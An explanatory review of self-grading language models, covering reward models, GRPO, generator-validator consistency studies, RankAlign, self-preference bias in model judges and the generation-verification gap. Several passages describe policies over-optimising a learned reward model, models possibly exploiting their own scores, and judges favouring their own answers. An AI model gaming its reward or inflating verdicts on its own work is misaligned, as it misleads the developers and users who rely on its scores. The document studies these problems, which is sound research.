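# Language models that judge their own answers: internal consistency and the need for a fixed reward model

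## What it means for one model to answer and to judge

Developers train a chatbot in two broad stages. First, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Then developers train it to give answers that people want, which requires telling better answers from worse ones many thousands of times. People are too slow and expensive to do this, so developers usually use a reward model, a second language model that learns from a limited number of human comparisons and then scores the first model's answers. The model in training is called the policy when it is writing answers.

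Some researchers use self-grading, in which the policy scores its own answers without a separate reward model. A unified model is a single set of weights that learns both to write answers and to judge them. The literature tends to conflate the question of whether this makes a model more coherent with the separate question of whether it really eliminates the reward model.

### How a reward model trains a policy

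OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors supplied the data. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. Every pair in a ranking counts as a comparison, so ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. The reward model began as a copy of the language model. The team removed the last layer, which outputs words, and trained the model to output a single number instead.

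The training rule comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the preference people expressed. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 73%. The loss is 0.31 if they did prefer A and 1.31 if they preferred B, in which case the weights change much more. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, because only the difference between scores matters, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

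The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the preferences of labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. A reward model therefore predicts a person's preferences about as well as another person would, but it still gets more than one in four comparisons wrong.

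Next the team froze the reward model and began reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (here proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from its starting point. The net reward for answer y to prompt x is r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability of y under the current policy, π₀(y|x) is its probability before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

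The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. In the classic measurement of this problem, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one reward model in place of human raters and trained others on its labels. As a policy was trained to raise its score from a learned reward model and moved further from its starting point, that score kept rising, while its score from the stand-in for human raters rose at first and then stalled or fell.

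### Three complaints

In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Moore Threads AI propose a unified model, objecting that this arrangement is costly, goes stale and wastes data.

This stage requires compute for several models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the policy, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting policy, which is needed to calculate the penalty. PPO adds a value model, which estimates how well an unfinished answer is going and is typically about as large as the policy. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of up to 175 billion parameters, partly to save compute and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

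Lu and colleagues call the staleness of a fixed reward model "competence mismatch". The policy improves during training and the reward model does not, so the reward model eventually has to score answers unlike any it learned from. Others had noticed this problem. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematical language model, retrains the reward model between rounds on fresh answers from the current policy, mixed with 10% of older data. *RLAnything* (2026) trains the reward model and the policy side by side. Both keep a separate reward model but continue to train it, so the complaint applies only to reward models that are frozen.

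It is harder to say how much freezing the reward model limits a policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling on what a policy can gain from M human comparisons. It grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where K measures how far the policy may drift from its start. The formula fitted well when they tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of humans. If K is not the limit, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a tenth. The ceiling holds for any method of turning the comparisons into a reward. So in this mathematical setting, unfreezing the reward model helps only if it adds information that the comparisons lacked, either from new labels or from what the language model already knew.

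The complaint about wasted data is that human preference pairs go to the reward model and never reach the policy, which receives only scores. Lu and colleagues call this problem "data silos". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) already avoids it without self-grading, by training the policy on the preference pairs with no reward model.

### Judging by prompt, and grading within a group

The simplest way to use a unified model as a judge is to show it a question with one or more answers and ask for a verdict. This works with any language model that follows instructions. A widely copied prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench tells the model to compare two answers impartially, lists criteria such as relevance, accuracy and depth, warns against favouring an answer for its position or length, and asks for a short explanation followed by A, B or a tie. Lu and colleagues instead show the model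 many answers at once and ask for a list of scores.

This requires no setup, but according to the textbook, prompted judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on the standard tests. The warnings in the MT-Bench prompt also address a real weakness. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes precautions against verdicts that change with the wording of the judge prompt and the order of the answers.

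Scores from a prompt are also rough, and it is unclear exactly what a 7 means. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, gets around this by using only relative scores. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in DeepSeek's runs, and a reward model or judge scores them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so their rewards are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. The group average replaces PPO's value model, so GRPO needs one fewer large model.

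Scores of 10, 8, 8 and 6 would produce the same rewards, so a model that grades itself gains nothing by raising all its scores by the same amount. But GRPO doesn't protect against a judge that ranks answers in the wrong order, and the highest-scoring answer in a group earns a positive reward even when every answer in the group is bad.

Two benchmarks recur in this work, one for answering and one for judging. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions and reports how often a GPT-4 judge prefers its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects the result for judges' preference for long answers. *RewardBench* (2024) tests judging with prompts from chat, reasoning and safety, each paired with a better and a worse answer that the model has to tell apart. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built its successor, *RewardBench 2*, to be harder, and models score about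 20 points lower on it on average.

### One sentence, two claims

Lu and colleagues conclude that their unified training "fosters models with greater internal consistency" and raises performance past the limit that a static reward model imposes. Earlier they list "a lack of internal consistency" among the faults of the two-model arrangement, but they never define the phrase. Their experiments report separate scores for answering and judging, which don't show whether a model's answers and verdicts agree. In the abstract of the conference version, which AAAI published in March 2026, they repeat only the claim about doing without a separate reward model.

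The claim that a model agrees with its own judgments is about how the finished model behaves, while the claim that it needs no fixed reward model is about where its training signal came from. Either could be true without the other, since a model might learn to agree with itself when trained with an ordinary frozen reward model, or might grade itself throughout training and still contradict itself.

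A model can contradict itself even when it uses the same weights to answer and to judge. Prompting a chatbot to mark its own work already uses one model for both roles, and *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example of this. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15, then responded "False" to the statement that 7+8=15. If unified models are more consistent than that, their training must be the reason.

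### Four meanings of "internal consistency"

Researchers use the word for at least four different properties. One question from the test set of Li and colleagues can illustrate them all: what is Bruce Willis's real first name? (It is Walter.)

Most literally, a model is internally consistent when its verdict on an answer matches the answer it gave. For example, it answers "Walter" and, when asked whether Walter is correct, says yes. This is generator-validator agreement. A model that approves of everything would get a perfect score on this check, so Li and colleagues either ask the model, at random, for a deliberately wrong answer, or pair its answer with an alternative and shuffle the two. Approving everything then scores no better than chance.

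Agreement can also hold between two measures of the model's preferences: its judgments when prompted as a judge, and its implicit reward. The implicit reward, derived from DPO, is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. It measures how much likelier an answer has become under the trained model than under a reference model. If training raises the probability of "Walter" from 10% to 30% and lowers that of "John" from 60% to 50%, the implicit reward favours Walter. The two measures agree if the model also chooses Walter when prompted as a judge. Zhou and colleagues call this agreement self-consistency, and they found that the two measures often conflict. Even when they agree on Walter, this model still answers John more often, so it often fails the test of Li and colleagues.

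A third usage is stability. A stable judge that picks Walter still picks him when the options swap places, when the developer uses a different judge prompt, and after another round of training. Zhou and colleagues average over two prompt templates and two orders to reduce such variation. *CREAM* (2024) addresses stability across training rounds by comparing the current model's ranking of answers with that of the model one round earlier. It uses the earlier model as a makeshift reference because a self-grading set-up often has no outside reward model to check against.

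Finally, a model can be consistent in the sense that it usually gives the answer it scores highest. Before training, it scores Walter highest but writes it in only 30% of attempts; afterwards, it writes Walter in 95%. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. The score can be the model's own verdict as judge or a measure of its confidence. Their theory uses the simplest score, the probability the model gives to the whole answer. Users would probably notice this kind of consistency first, because the model's answers vary less from one attempt to the next.

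None of the four implies that the answer is right, and every example would still work with John in place of Walter. Inconsistency is more informative, because a model that answers Walter and then rejects Walter has made a mistake. Li and colleagues argue that answers on which both roles agree are more likely to be correct, so they use those answers as training data. That assumption is reasonable when the two roles fail on different questions, but poor when the same gap in their shared weights causes both to fail.

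### What still comes from outside

The difficulty with the claim about the reward model is that a developer can remove the reward model and still train on the human labels behind it. It is more useful to track outside signals, meaning any training signals that the model did not produce. These include human preference rankings, whether they train a reward model, a policy through DPO, or a unified model's judging. They also include answer keys for mathematics, program tests for code, and the verdicts of another model, often a larger one. Written principles count too, as in Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model critiques and revises answers according to a list of principles.

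Some outside signals are easy to overlook. Zhou and colleagues say the model alone produced their preference data, without human annotation, but they first trained it to judge using 2,000 examples. Someone also had to write the judge prompt, including the criteria for a good answer.

Lu and colleagues use the model's own scores as the reward only for open-ended prompts. They use rule-based checks for mathematics and coding problems, and they train the model to judge on external preference rankings. They regard these rankings as essential, because a model that learned only from its own scores might find ways to exploit them.

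## How often models agree with their own answers

In 2023, Li and colleagues measured generator-validator agreement in several models. They randomly asked for either a correct or a deliberately wrong answer, or shuffled two options, so a model that always says yes or always picks option A would score only 50%.

The researchers used six tasks. In the arithmetic task, the model adds or subtracts numbers of up to five digits. Planned arithmetic is harder: given 4×19 + 3×11 = 109, the model has to change one number on the left so that the total is 52 (changing the 4 to a 1 works). For trivia questions, the model writes a correct answer and a misleading one, then has to pick the correct one. For style transfer, it rewrites a sentence to be more humorous, for example, and then chooses the more humorous of the two versions. In the harmful-questions task, it gives a harmless or harmful reply to a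 dangerous question and then judges whether the reply is harmful. In prompt prioritisation, the model has to write in character, for example as an advocate of gun control, on an assignment that conflicts with the character's beliefs. It then judges which of two characters wrote the text.

Agreement between answers and verdicts in June 2023, in per cent (chance is 50%):

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
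|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.7 | 75.6 | 53.9 |
| Planned arithmetic | 66.0 | 62.0 | 50.2 |
| Prompt prioritisation | 79.6 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| Trivia questions | 89.6 | 95.3 | 79.9 |
| Style transfer | 92.6 | 94.3 | 74.6 |
| Harmful questions | – | – | 51.6 |
| Average | 79.1 | 75.8 | 59.9 |

Alpaca-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, was at or near chance on four of the six tasks. The averages for the GPT models leave out the harmful questions task because those models gave the same stock reply to every prompt in it. Without that task, Alpaca's average would be 61.5%.

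A low score doesn't show whether the answer or the verdict was at fault. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model told to write as a gun-control advocate praises the right to bear arms, then judges that a supporter of the Second Amendment wrote the text. The verdict is sensible, but the test counts it as a contradiction. GPT-4's 52% on prompt prioritisation may therefore come largely from failing to stay in character.

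High scores can be misleading too. In style transfer, the model always chooses between its own rewrite and a sentence it didn't write. Shuffling the options reveals when a model always picks A, but a model that always picks its own text would still score 100%.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B with a method they call consistency fine-tuning. The model first answers a set of prompts and gives a verdict on each answer. The researchers discard every case in which the answer and verdict disagree, and train the model to make the remaining answers and verdicts more likely. In the next round, the trained model produces new answers and verdicts, more of which agree, and the researchers train the original Alpaca-30B on those. The prompts are the only outside input, since the method uses no human labels or answer keys.

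The paper's abstract and introduction give slightly different figures for the gains: 16% and 14% for answer quality, 6.3% and 6.5% for verdict accuracy. Both put the starting agreement at 60%, but the table of training results starts at 65.1%, because there the model reasons step by step on the two arithmetic tasks. Averaging the per-task results gives the following, in per cent:

| Stage | Agreement | Answer quality | Verdict accuracy |
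|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.1 | 63.9 | 79.9 |
| After round 1 | 85.9 | 76.4 | 87.2 |
| After round 2 | 93.0 | 77.5 | 88.3 |
| After round 3 | 94.1 | 73.9 | 88.4 |

As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the model on all the answers and verdicts, without filtering. Its agreement slipped to 63.4% and its answer quality barely changed, so the improvement came from the filter. With filtering, agreement also rose on material outside the training set, for example from 66% to 87% on new writing styles.

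On the trivia questions, the answers on which both roles agreed scored 10% higher than the rest, which supports the assumption behind the filter. The filter helps most when the two roles have different strengths. When one role is much stronger, only the weaker one improves, and when both are weak the filter may not help. With the smaller Alpaca-7B, agreement on style transfer rose from 61% to 82% while the quality of the rewrites fell from 61% to 60%.

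On planned arithmetic, agreement rose from 82% to 97% between the first and third rounds, while the share of correct answers fell from 63% to 47.5%. Half of the prompts in this task tell the model to give a wrong answer, which is easy to do. If the figures cover the same prompts, the model must have approved nearly all of its wrong answers on the other half. Its accuracy as a judge stayed at 96%, which is only possible if that test used different answers. So a model can be a good judge in general and still fail to catch its own mistakes.

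### From one answer to a ranking of all of them

Li and colleagues check only answers that the model itself produces, but a judge often has to score answers that the model would rarely write. To cover these, *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares two scores for every candidate answer to a question.

The answer score is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model begins its response with the candidate's first token (a word or part of a word). The verdict score is log(P("yes")/P("no")) when the model judges the candidate. If a model is consistent in this sense, it gives higher verdict scores to the answers it is more likely to write, and the correlation between the two scores is close to 1. Both scores differ from the implicit reward, which measures how far training has shifted an answer's probability.

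Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B gives "fruit" as the most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of", but says no when asked whether olives are fruit. The correlation between its scores for generating and judging answers was 0.76 on naming the category that a thing belongs to, 0.58 on judging synonyms in context, 0.19 on trivia and 0.06 on predicting the last word of a passage. The last two datasets contain only correct answers, which lowers the correlation because there are no wrong answers that would get low scores on both.

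The training method, also called RankAlign, takes two question-answer pairs whose answer scores clearly differ and trains the verdicts to follow the same order. The loss is −log σ(u₁ − u₂), where u₁ is the log-probability of "Yes" for the pair with the higher answer score and u₂ is the same for the other pair. Suppose the model is more likely to write "insect" for a bee than "food" for a kebab, but gives "Yes" a probability of 40% for the bee and 60% for the kebab. The loss is then 0.92, and swapping those two probabilities would lower it to 0.51. The loss doesn't depend on whether either answer is true.

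Rodriguez and colleagues trained three small models in this way and raised the correlation by 0.32 on average. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation rose to 0.94 on categories, 0.77 on synonyms, 0.57 on trivia and 0.60 on last words. A version of consistency fine-tuning adapted to this setting slightly lowered the correlation on categories and synonyms.

The paper describes the loss of accuracy from training as mild, which is true of some of its results but not of Gemma-2-2B on trivia. The score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct answer's place in the model's list, scaled so that a model that always puts it first scores 100. Gemma's score fell from 52.8 to 9.6, and the share of correct answers it approved fell from 64% to 40%. Its writing and judging of answers agreed more after training, but both got worse. The Llama models kept most of their accuracy in writing answers.

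Training on one task had mixed effects on the others. Training Gemma on categories raised its correlation on synonyms by 0.13, and training it on synonyms raised its correlation on categories by 0.05. Training on trivia lowered its correlation on categories by 0.20 and on synonyms by 0.19, while training on last words lowered them by 0.07 and 0.27. With Llama-3.2-3B, trivia training raised the correlation on synonyms by 0.15 and had no effect on categories. Rewording the prompts also weakened the effect of training. With one variant, the trained Gemma's correlation on categories fell from 0.94 to 0.77, still well above the untrained model's 0.54.

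RankAlign trains a model's judgments of answers to agree more closely with how likely the model is to write those answers. Training in the opposite direction worked less well in these experiments. This is a serious drawback for a model that will grade itself, because ranking answers by how likely the model already is to write them adds no new information.

### Why the two scores should not match exactly

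Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in the follow-up, *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, that a perfect correlation was the wrong goal. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for the same condition, so a good judge should approve both. But a model will write "heart attack" far more often, and that isn't inconsistent.

The correction comes from an idealised agent that is unsure which answers are correct. When asked for a correct answer, the agent never gives one it believes to be wrong, and when asked for a wrong answer, it never gives one it believes to be correct. Its probability of writing an answer when asked for a correct one is therefore its confidence that the answer is correct, multiplied by how readily it picks that wording from the answers it accepts. The same reasoning applies when it is asked for a wrong answer. Dividing the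 first probability by the second and rearranging gives p_V/(1 − p_V) = (p_G/p_G′) × r. Here p_V is the probability that the judge approves the answer, and p_G and p_G′ are the probabilities of writing it when asked for a correct answer and for a wrong one. The factor r compares how readily the agent picks the wording in the two cases. If common phrases are equally common in both, r is about 1 and can be ignored.

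Suppose a model asked for a correct answer writes "heart attack" 60% of the time and "myocardial infarction" 6% of the time. When asked for a wrong answer, it writes them 0.6% and 0.06% of the time. Both names are 100 times as likely when the model is asked for a correct answer, so a consistent judge should be about 99% sure that each is correct. Rodriguez and colleagues can't measure r in a real model, so they assume that it is close to 1.

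Correcting for common wording raised the correlation before any training. Gemma-2-9B's correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.44 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and from 0.32 to 0.50 on naming members of a category. Some of the apparent inconsistency in earlier measurements therefore came from a preference for common words. On programming problems, the newer Gemma-4-31B gained less, from 0.34 to 0.39, and a version of the correction that takes less compute lowered its correlation to 0.22.

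They also trained models with the corrected score, this time moving the answers towards the verdicts, and chose tasks on which the models judged answers better than they wrote them. Gemma-4-31B reached a correlation of 0.76 on programming problems, against 0.49 with consistency fine-tuning, and its verdicts became more accurate. This training used an outside signal, since some of the answers were labelled correct or incorrect. The tests covered fixed sets of candidate answers, and the researchers did not show that the answers the model would give had improved.

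### Measurements on newer models

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports the broadest recent study of agreement, covering ten models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Mancoridis and Hitzig wrote twelve tests and applied them to 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule or a drug interaction, for a total of 3,951 checks. In one test, the model gives an example of a concept and then judges whether the example is valid. In another, it gives a correct answer with deliberately bad reasoning and then judges whether the reasoning is bad. In two others, it alters a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct and then solves the altered question.

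Models agreed with their own answers 94% of the time for single examples and 80% for lists of examples. Agreement was 79% for bad reasoning, though GPT-4o agreed with itself every time and GPT-5 only 47% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at 46%, when the model had to write an incomplete explanation and later recognise it as incomplete.

Ten of the twelve tests count "yes" as agreement, even those about deliberately bad work, where the question is whether the reasoning is wrong. A model that always says yes would therefore pass all ten, which is the flaw that Li and colleagues removed. Mancoridis and Hitzig rescale the scores so that 50% becomes 0, but this corrects for random guessing and not for a habit of saying yes. They acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this habit from consistency, though the 46% result shows that the models sometimes say no. The two multiple-choice tests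 don't have this flaw. In the study's medical sample, agreement on them was 0.47 and 0.61 on the rescaled scale, while agreement on nine of the ten yes-or-no tests was 0.70 or higher. The difference may reflect a habit of saying yes, or it may just be harder to alter a question correctly and then solve it.

These results therefore can't show whether models have become more consistent since 2023. No published test of the leading 2026 models appears to use Li and colleagues' safeguards. Other work uses similar terms for different things. In *UQ* (2025), a test of models on unsolved questions, the "generator-validator gap" compares how accurately a model answers with how accurately it checks another model's answers. *UQ* found that models that answer more accurately don't always check answers more accurately.

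Mancoridis and Hitzig also tested whether agreement makes a model safer. They measured how often each model repeated clinician-checked mistakes that chatbots had made in medical conversations. Models that agreed with themselves more often repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for scores on medical exam questions (p = 0.036). The evidence is thin because the comparison involves few models and the link weakens substantially without the test of incomplete explanations. Within a single model, the concepts on which it was most consistent were no more prone to mistakes (p = 0.66). The study gives no reason to treat high agreement as a sign of reliability, but it doesn't establish that agreement is harmful.

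### Judges that favour their own text

A model may approve its own answer because the answer is good or because the text resembles what it would write. Researchers call the second tendency self-preference bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) credit Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) with showing that models can recognise their own writing and favour it in tasks such as summarising news.

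Early measures counted how often a judge preferred its own answers to another model's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, point out that this rate reflects quality as well as bias, since a strong model should prefer its own answers to a weak model's. They write the probability that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the true difference in quality and b is the bias. They then subtract σ(δ), the probability that an unbiased judge would pick the same answer, which they estimate from the combined verdicts of three other models. On a sample of 100 comparisons, those combined verdicts matched human choices 74% of the time.

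Subtracting the panel's preference can reverse the conclusion about whether a model favours its own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it preferred its own 52.3% of the time, while Llama as judge preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The panel of three preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers even though it preferred them more often than Llama did. Rewriting both models' answers in the same style reduced the bias, in one case from 18.7 points to 7.2, which suggests that some of it is a preference for familiar style.

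Chen and colleagues also report that small models are much more biased than large ones, with a bias of 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. The small model's figure may have little to do with favouritism, because a judge that picks at random chooses its own answer half the time. If the panel prefers that answer in only 8% of cases, the judge scores 42 points without favouring itself.

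Ansari and colleagues tested newer models by having different judges rank the same answers. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. All eight then ranked the eight answers to each question, which were shown in random order without their authors' names. A model's bias is the average rank the other seven judges gave its answer minus the rank it gave that answer itself. If the others rank an answer fifth on average and its author ranks it second, the bias is +3. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

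All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answer at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked it at about 4.7. The win rate is a poor measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5, for example, ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but most of that was warranted, because the other judges also put its answers at about second place. Its bias was 0.97 places. Random ranking can't explain its bias, because it would have moved a strong answer down towards the middle. Random ranking could explain the bias of only 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B, the weakest answerer, because it would move a weak answer up.

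Removing the scoring criteria left the average bias almost unchanged, at 1.26. On 200 of the questions, revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. So the judges didn't need to know that an answer was their own to favour it, and Ansari and colleagues think the judges respond to style, formatting or ways of reasoning. A judge's scores and rankings could also conflict. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A developer who checked only the scores would conclude that Terra underrated its own answers.

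Other studies find the same tendency but with more variation. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every model it tested as a judge of images and text. The bias was relatively weak in GPT-4o and strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro. *UDA* (2025) found that some judges under-rate their own answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the bias ranged from −38% to +90% relative to other judges.

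All of these comparisons use other models' judgments as the standard, and those models have their own biases. In Ansari and colleagues' data, doubling an answer's length improved its rank by 1.31 places. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet clear whether the other models or the answer's own model came closer to a clinician's view.

The bias that Ansari and colleagues report and the consistency that Li and colleagues report can be the same behaviour. A model writes the answer that best fits its idea of a good answer, then judges it to be good. Whether this is a problem for self-grading depends on how the model judges its wrong answers. With an answer key, a researcher could check whether a model approves its own wrong answers more often than equally wrong answers from other models.

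## What theory says about learning from one's own judgment

A model can learn from its own verdicts only if it accepts its right answers more often than its wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a quantity called the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that a model f writes, for instance the share that are correct. A judge g reads the answers and discards the ones it rejects. The gap is the difference in quality between the answers that remain and the full set:

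gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. When it judges its own answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Two thirds of those 54 answers are right, which is 26.7 percentage points above the original 40%. If the developer then trains the model to imitate the 54 answers, its accuracy should rise to about 66.7%, minus whatever it loses by imitating them imperfectly.

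A judge that accepts all 100 answers always agrees with the model, so the gap is zero, but it keeps the 60 wrong answers and the model learns nothing. The judge in the example improves the model because it rejects 46 of the 100 answers. Rejecting answers isn't enough by itself, since a judge that rejects half of them at random leaves accuracy at 40%. A developer therefore can't tell from generator-validator agreement alone whether self-grading will help.

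Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the judge's acceptance rate for right answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Here the odds start at 40 to 60 and the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds become 2 to 1. If the judge's mistakes were independent in every round, the odds would triple each time, and accuracy would rise from 66.7% to 85.7% and then 94.7%. If it made the same mistakes every time, it would accept the same 18 wrong answers again, and the second round would not improve accuracy.

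Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. The model in the example gained 26.7 of a possible 60 points, or 44%. The relative gap makes strong and weak models easier to compare, because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few remaining mistakes are probably hard to spot.

### How large the gap is in real models

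Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which are trained to predict text but not to chat, mostly from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set, and then judged each answer once. The researchers asked the models to label an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", to reason step by step before giving a score or a yes-or-no verdict, or to compare answers in a knockout tournament.

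They conclude that small models can't improve themselves. For Qwen models with half a billion parameters and for Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative under nearly all ways of judging, although these models did get some questions right. An exception appears in another of the paper's tables, where Qwen-2 0.5B has a gap of 3.39 points with the "Correct" or "Incorrect" method, compared with 2.38 points for the 72-billion-parameter model. Both figures use the cut-off for accepting an answer that worked best, and finding that cut-off takes an answer key, so even this careful test of self-judgment used a small outside signal.

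With step-by-step scoring, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to pretrain a model, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap was larger with a larger judge and smaller with a larger answering model, holding the other model fixed. So a developer who already has a stronger model would gain more by using it as the judge than by having the weaker model grade itself, though the verdicts would then come from outside the model being trained.

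Self-judgment added almost nothing on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia-like questions, Qwen-2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters were right 14%, 29% and 41% of the time, and filtering improved each score by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues' explanation is that a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, so a model that never learned that Bruce Willis's first name is Walter can neither write the name nor recognise it.

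Li and colleagues' trivia result fits this better than it seems to. About 80% of Alpaca-30B's answers passed their agreement check. If the 10% advantage of those answers over the rest means ten percentage points, they were only about two points better than the full set.

Song and colleagues tested self-judgment on 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. Sudoku should suit the method, because checking a finished grid is much easier than solving one, but only the largest models benefited. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 percentage points. Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% and gained nothing. The researchers suspect that training text contains a lot of checked mathematics but very little checked sudoku. If so, self-judgment helps on an easily checked task only when the model has learned how to check it.

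### Why the gap closes

Song and colleagues then trained four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on their own accepted answers over several rounds. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for every size. When the 7-billion-parameter model used "Correct" or "Incorrect" labels, the gap shrank almost to zero after one round.

This is closer to the case in which the judge repeats its mistakes than to the case in which it makes new ones. The researchers also measured how often at least one of k attempts at a question was right, and the results support that reading. This rate rose with training for small k but fell for large k. The trained model was right more often on its first try but had lost some of the rare correct answers it used to reach after many tries. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge failed to recognise rare correct answers,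 and that the model settled on wrong ones for those questions.

Different ways of asking a model for a verdict led to partly different mistakes. For Qwen-2 72B, the best single method had a gap of 2.51 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three methods raised it to 3.65. A developer can therefore get more from a model's own judgment by asking for it in several ways, but this doesn't help with answers that every method misjudges.

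The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved more in the first round than the gap predicted. The extra improvement came from formatting, as the models learned to put the final answer where the scoring program looked for it. In an experiment that reports only accuracy before and after self-training, this gain would look like better judgment. All the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so its results on size and speed may not hold for current models.

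### Sharpening

It is puzzling that a model can improve by learning from its own judgment if it receives no new information. Under the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing data can't add information about the world. Huang and colleagues accept this and argue that self-training sharpens the model, which makes information it already has easier to reach.

The argument depends on the fact that language models write one token at a time. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses evenly among three continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After B, it nearly always continues the same way, and that answer has a probability of 36%. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts with A and ends up with a 20% answer. Calculating the probability of a given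 answer is easy, but finding the most likely answer is intractable in the worst case.

One way to sharpen a model is to sample many answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest score and train the model to write it. Suppose the score is the model's own probability for an answer, and the likeliest answer has a probability of 5%. A batch of 50 samples then contains that answer 92% of the time, and a model that learned perfectly from these batches would give it in about 92% of single attempts. The developer searches once, during training, so users don't have to repeat the search for every question.

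Finding a model's likeliest answer takes more samples when that answer has a low probability. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient as the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the likeliest answer. They prove that in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. Halving the share of prompts on which the method may fail roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. They also show that when the likeliest answer has a probability above 50%, picking the likeliest token at each step always finds it.

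Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, are much more sceptical about self-improvement but make a compatible point about hidden information. Their example can be restated as a prize hidden in one of eight closed boxes. The boxes always contain three bits of information about where the prize is, but someone with time to open only four learns two bits on average, while someone with time to open all eight learns all three.

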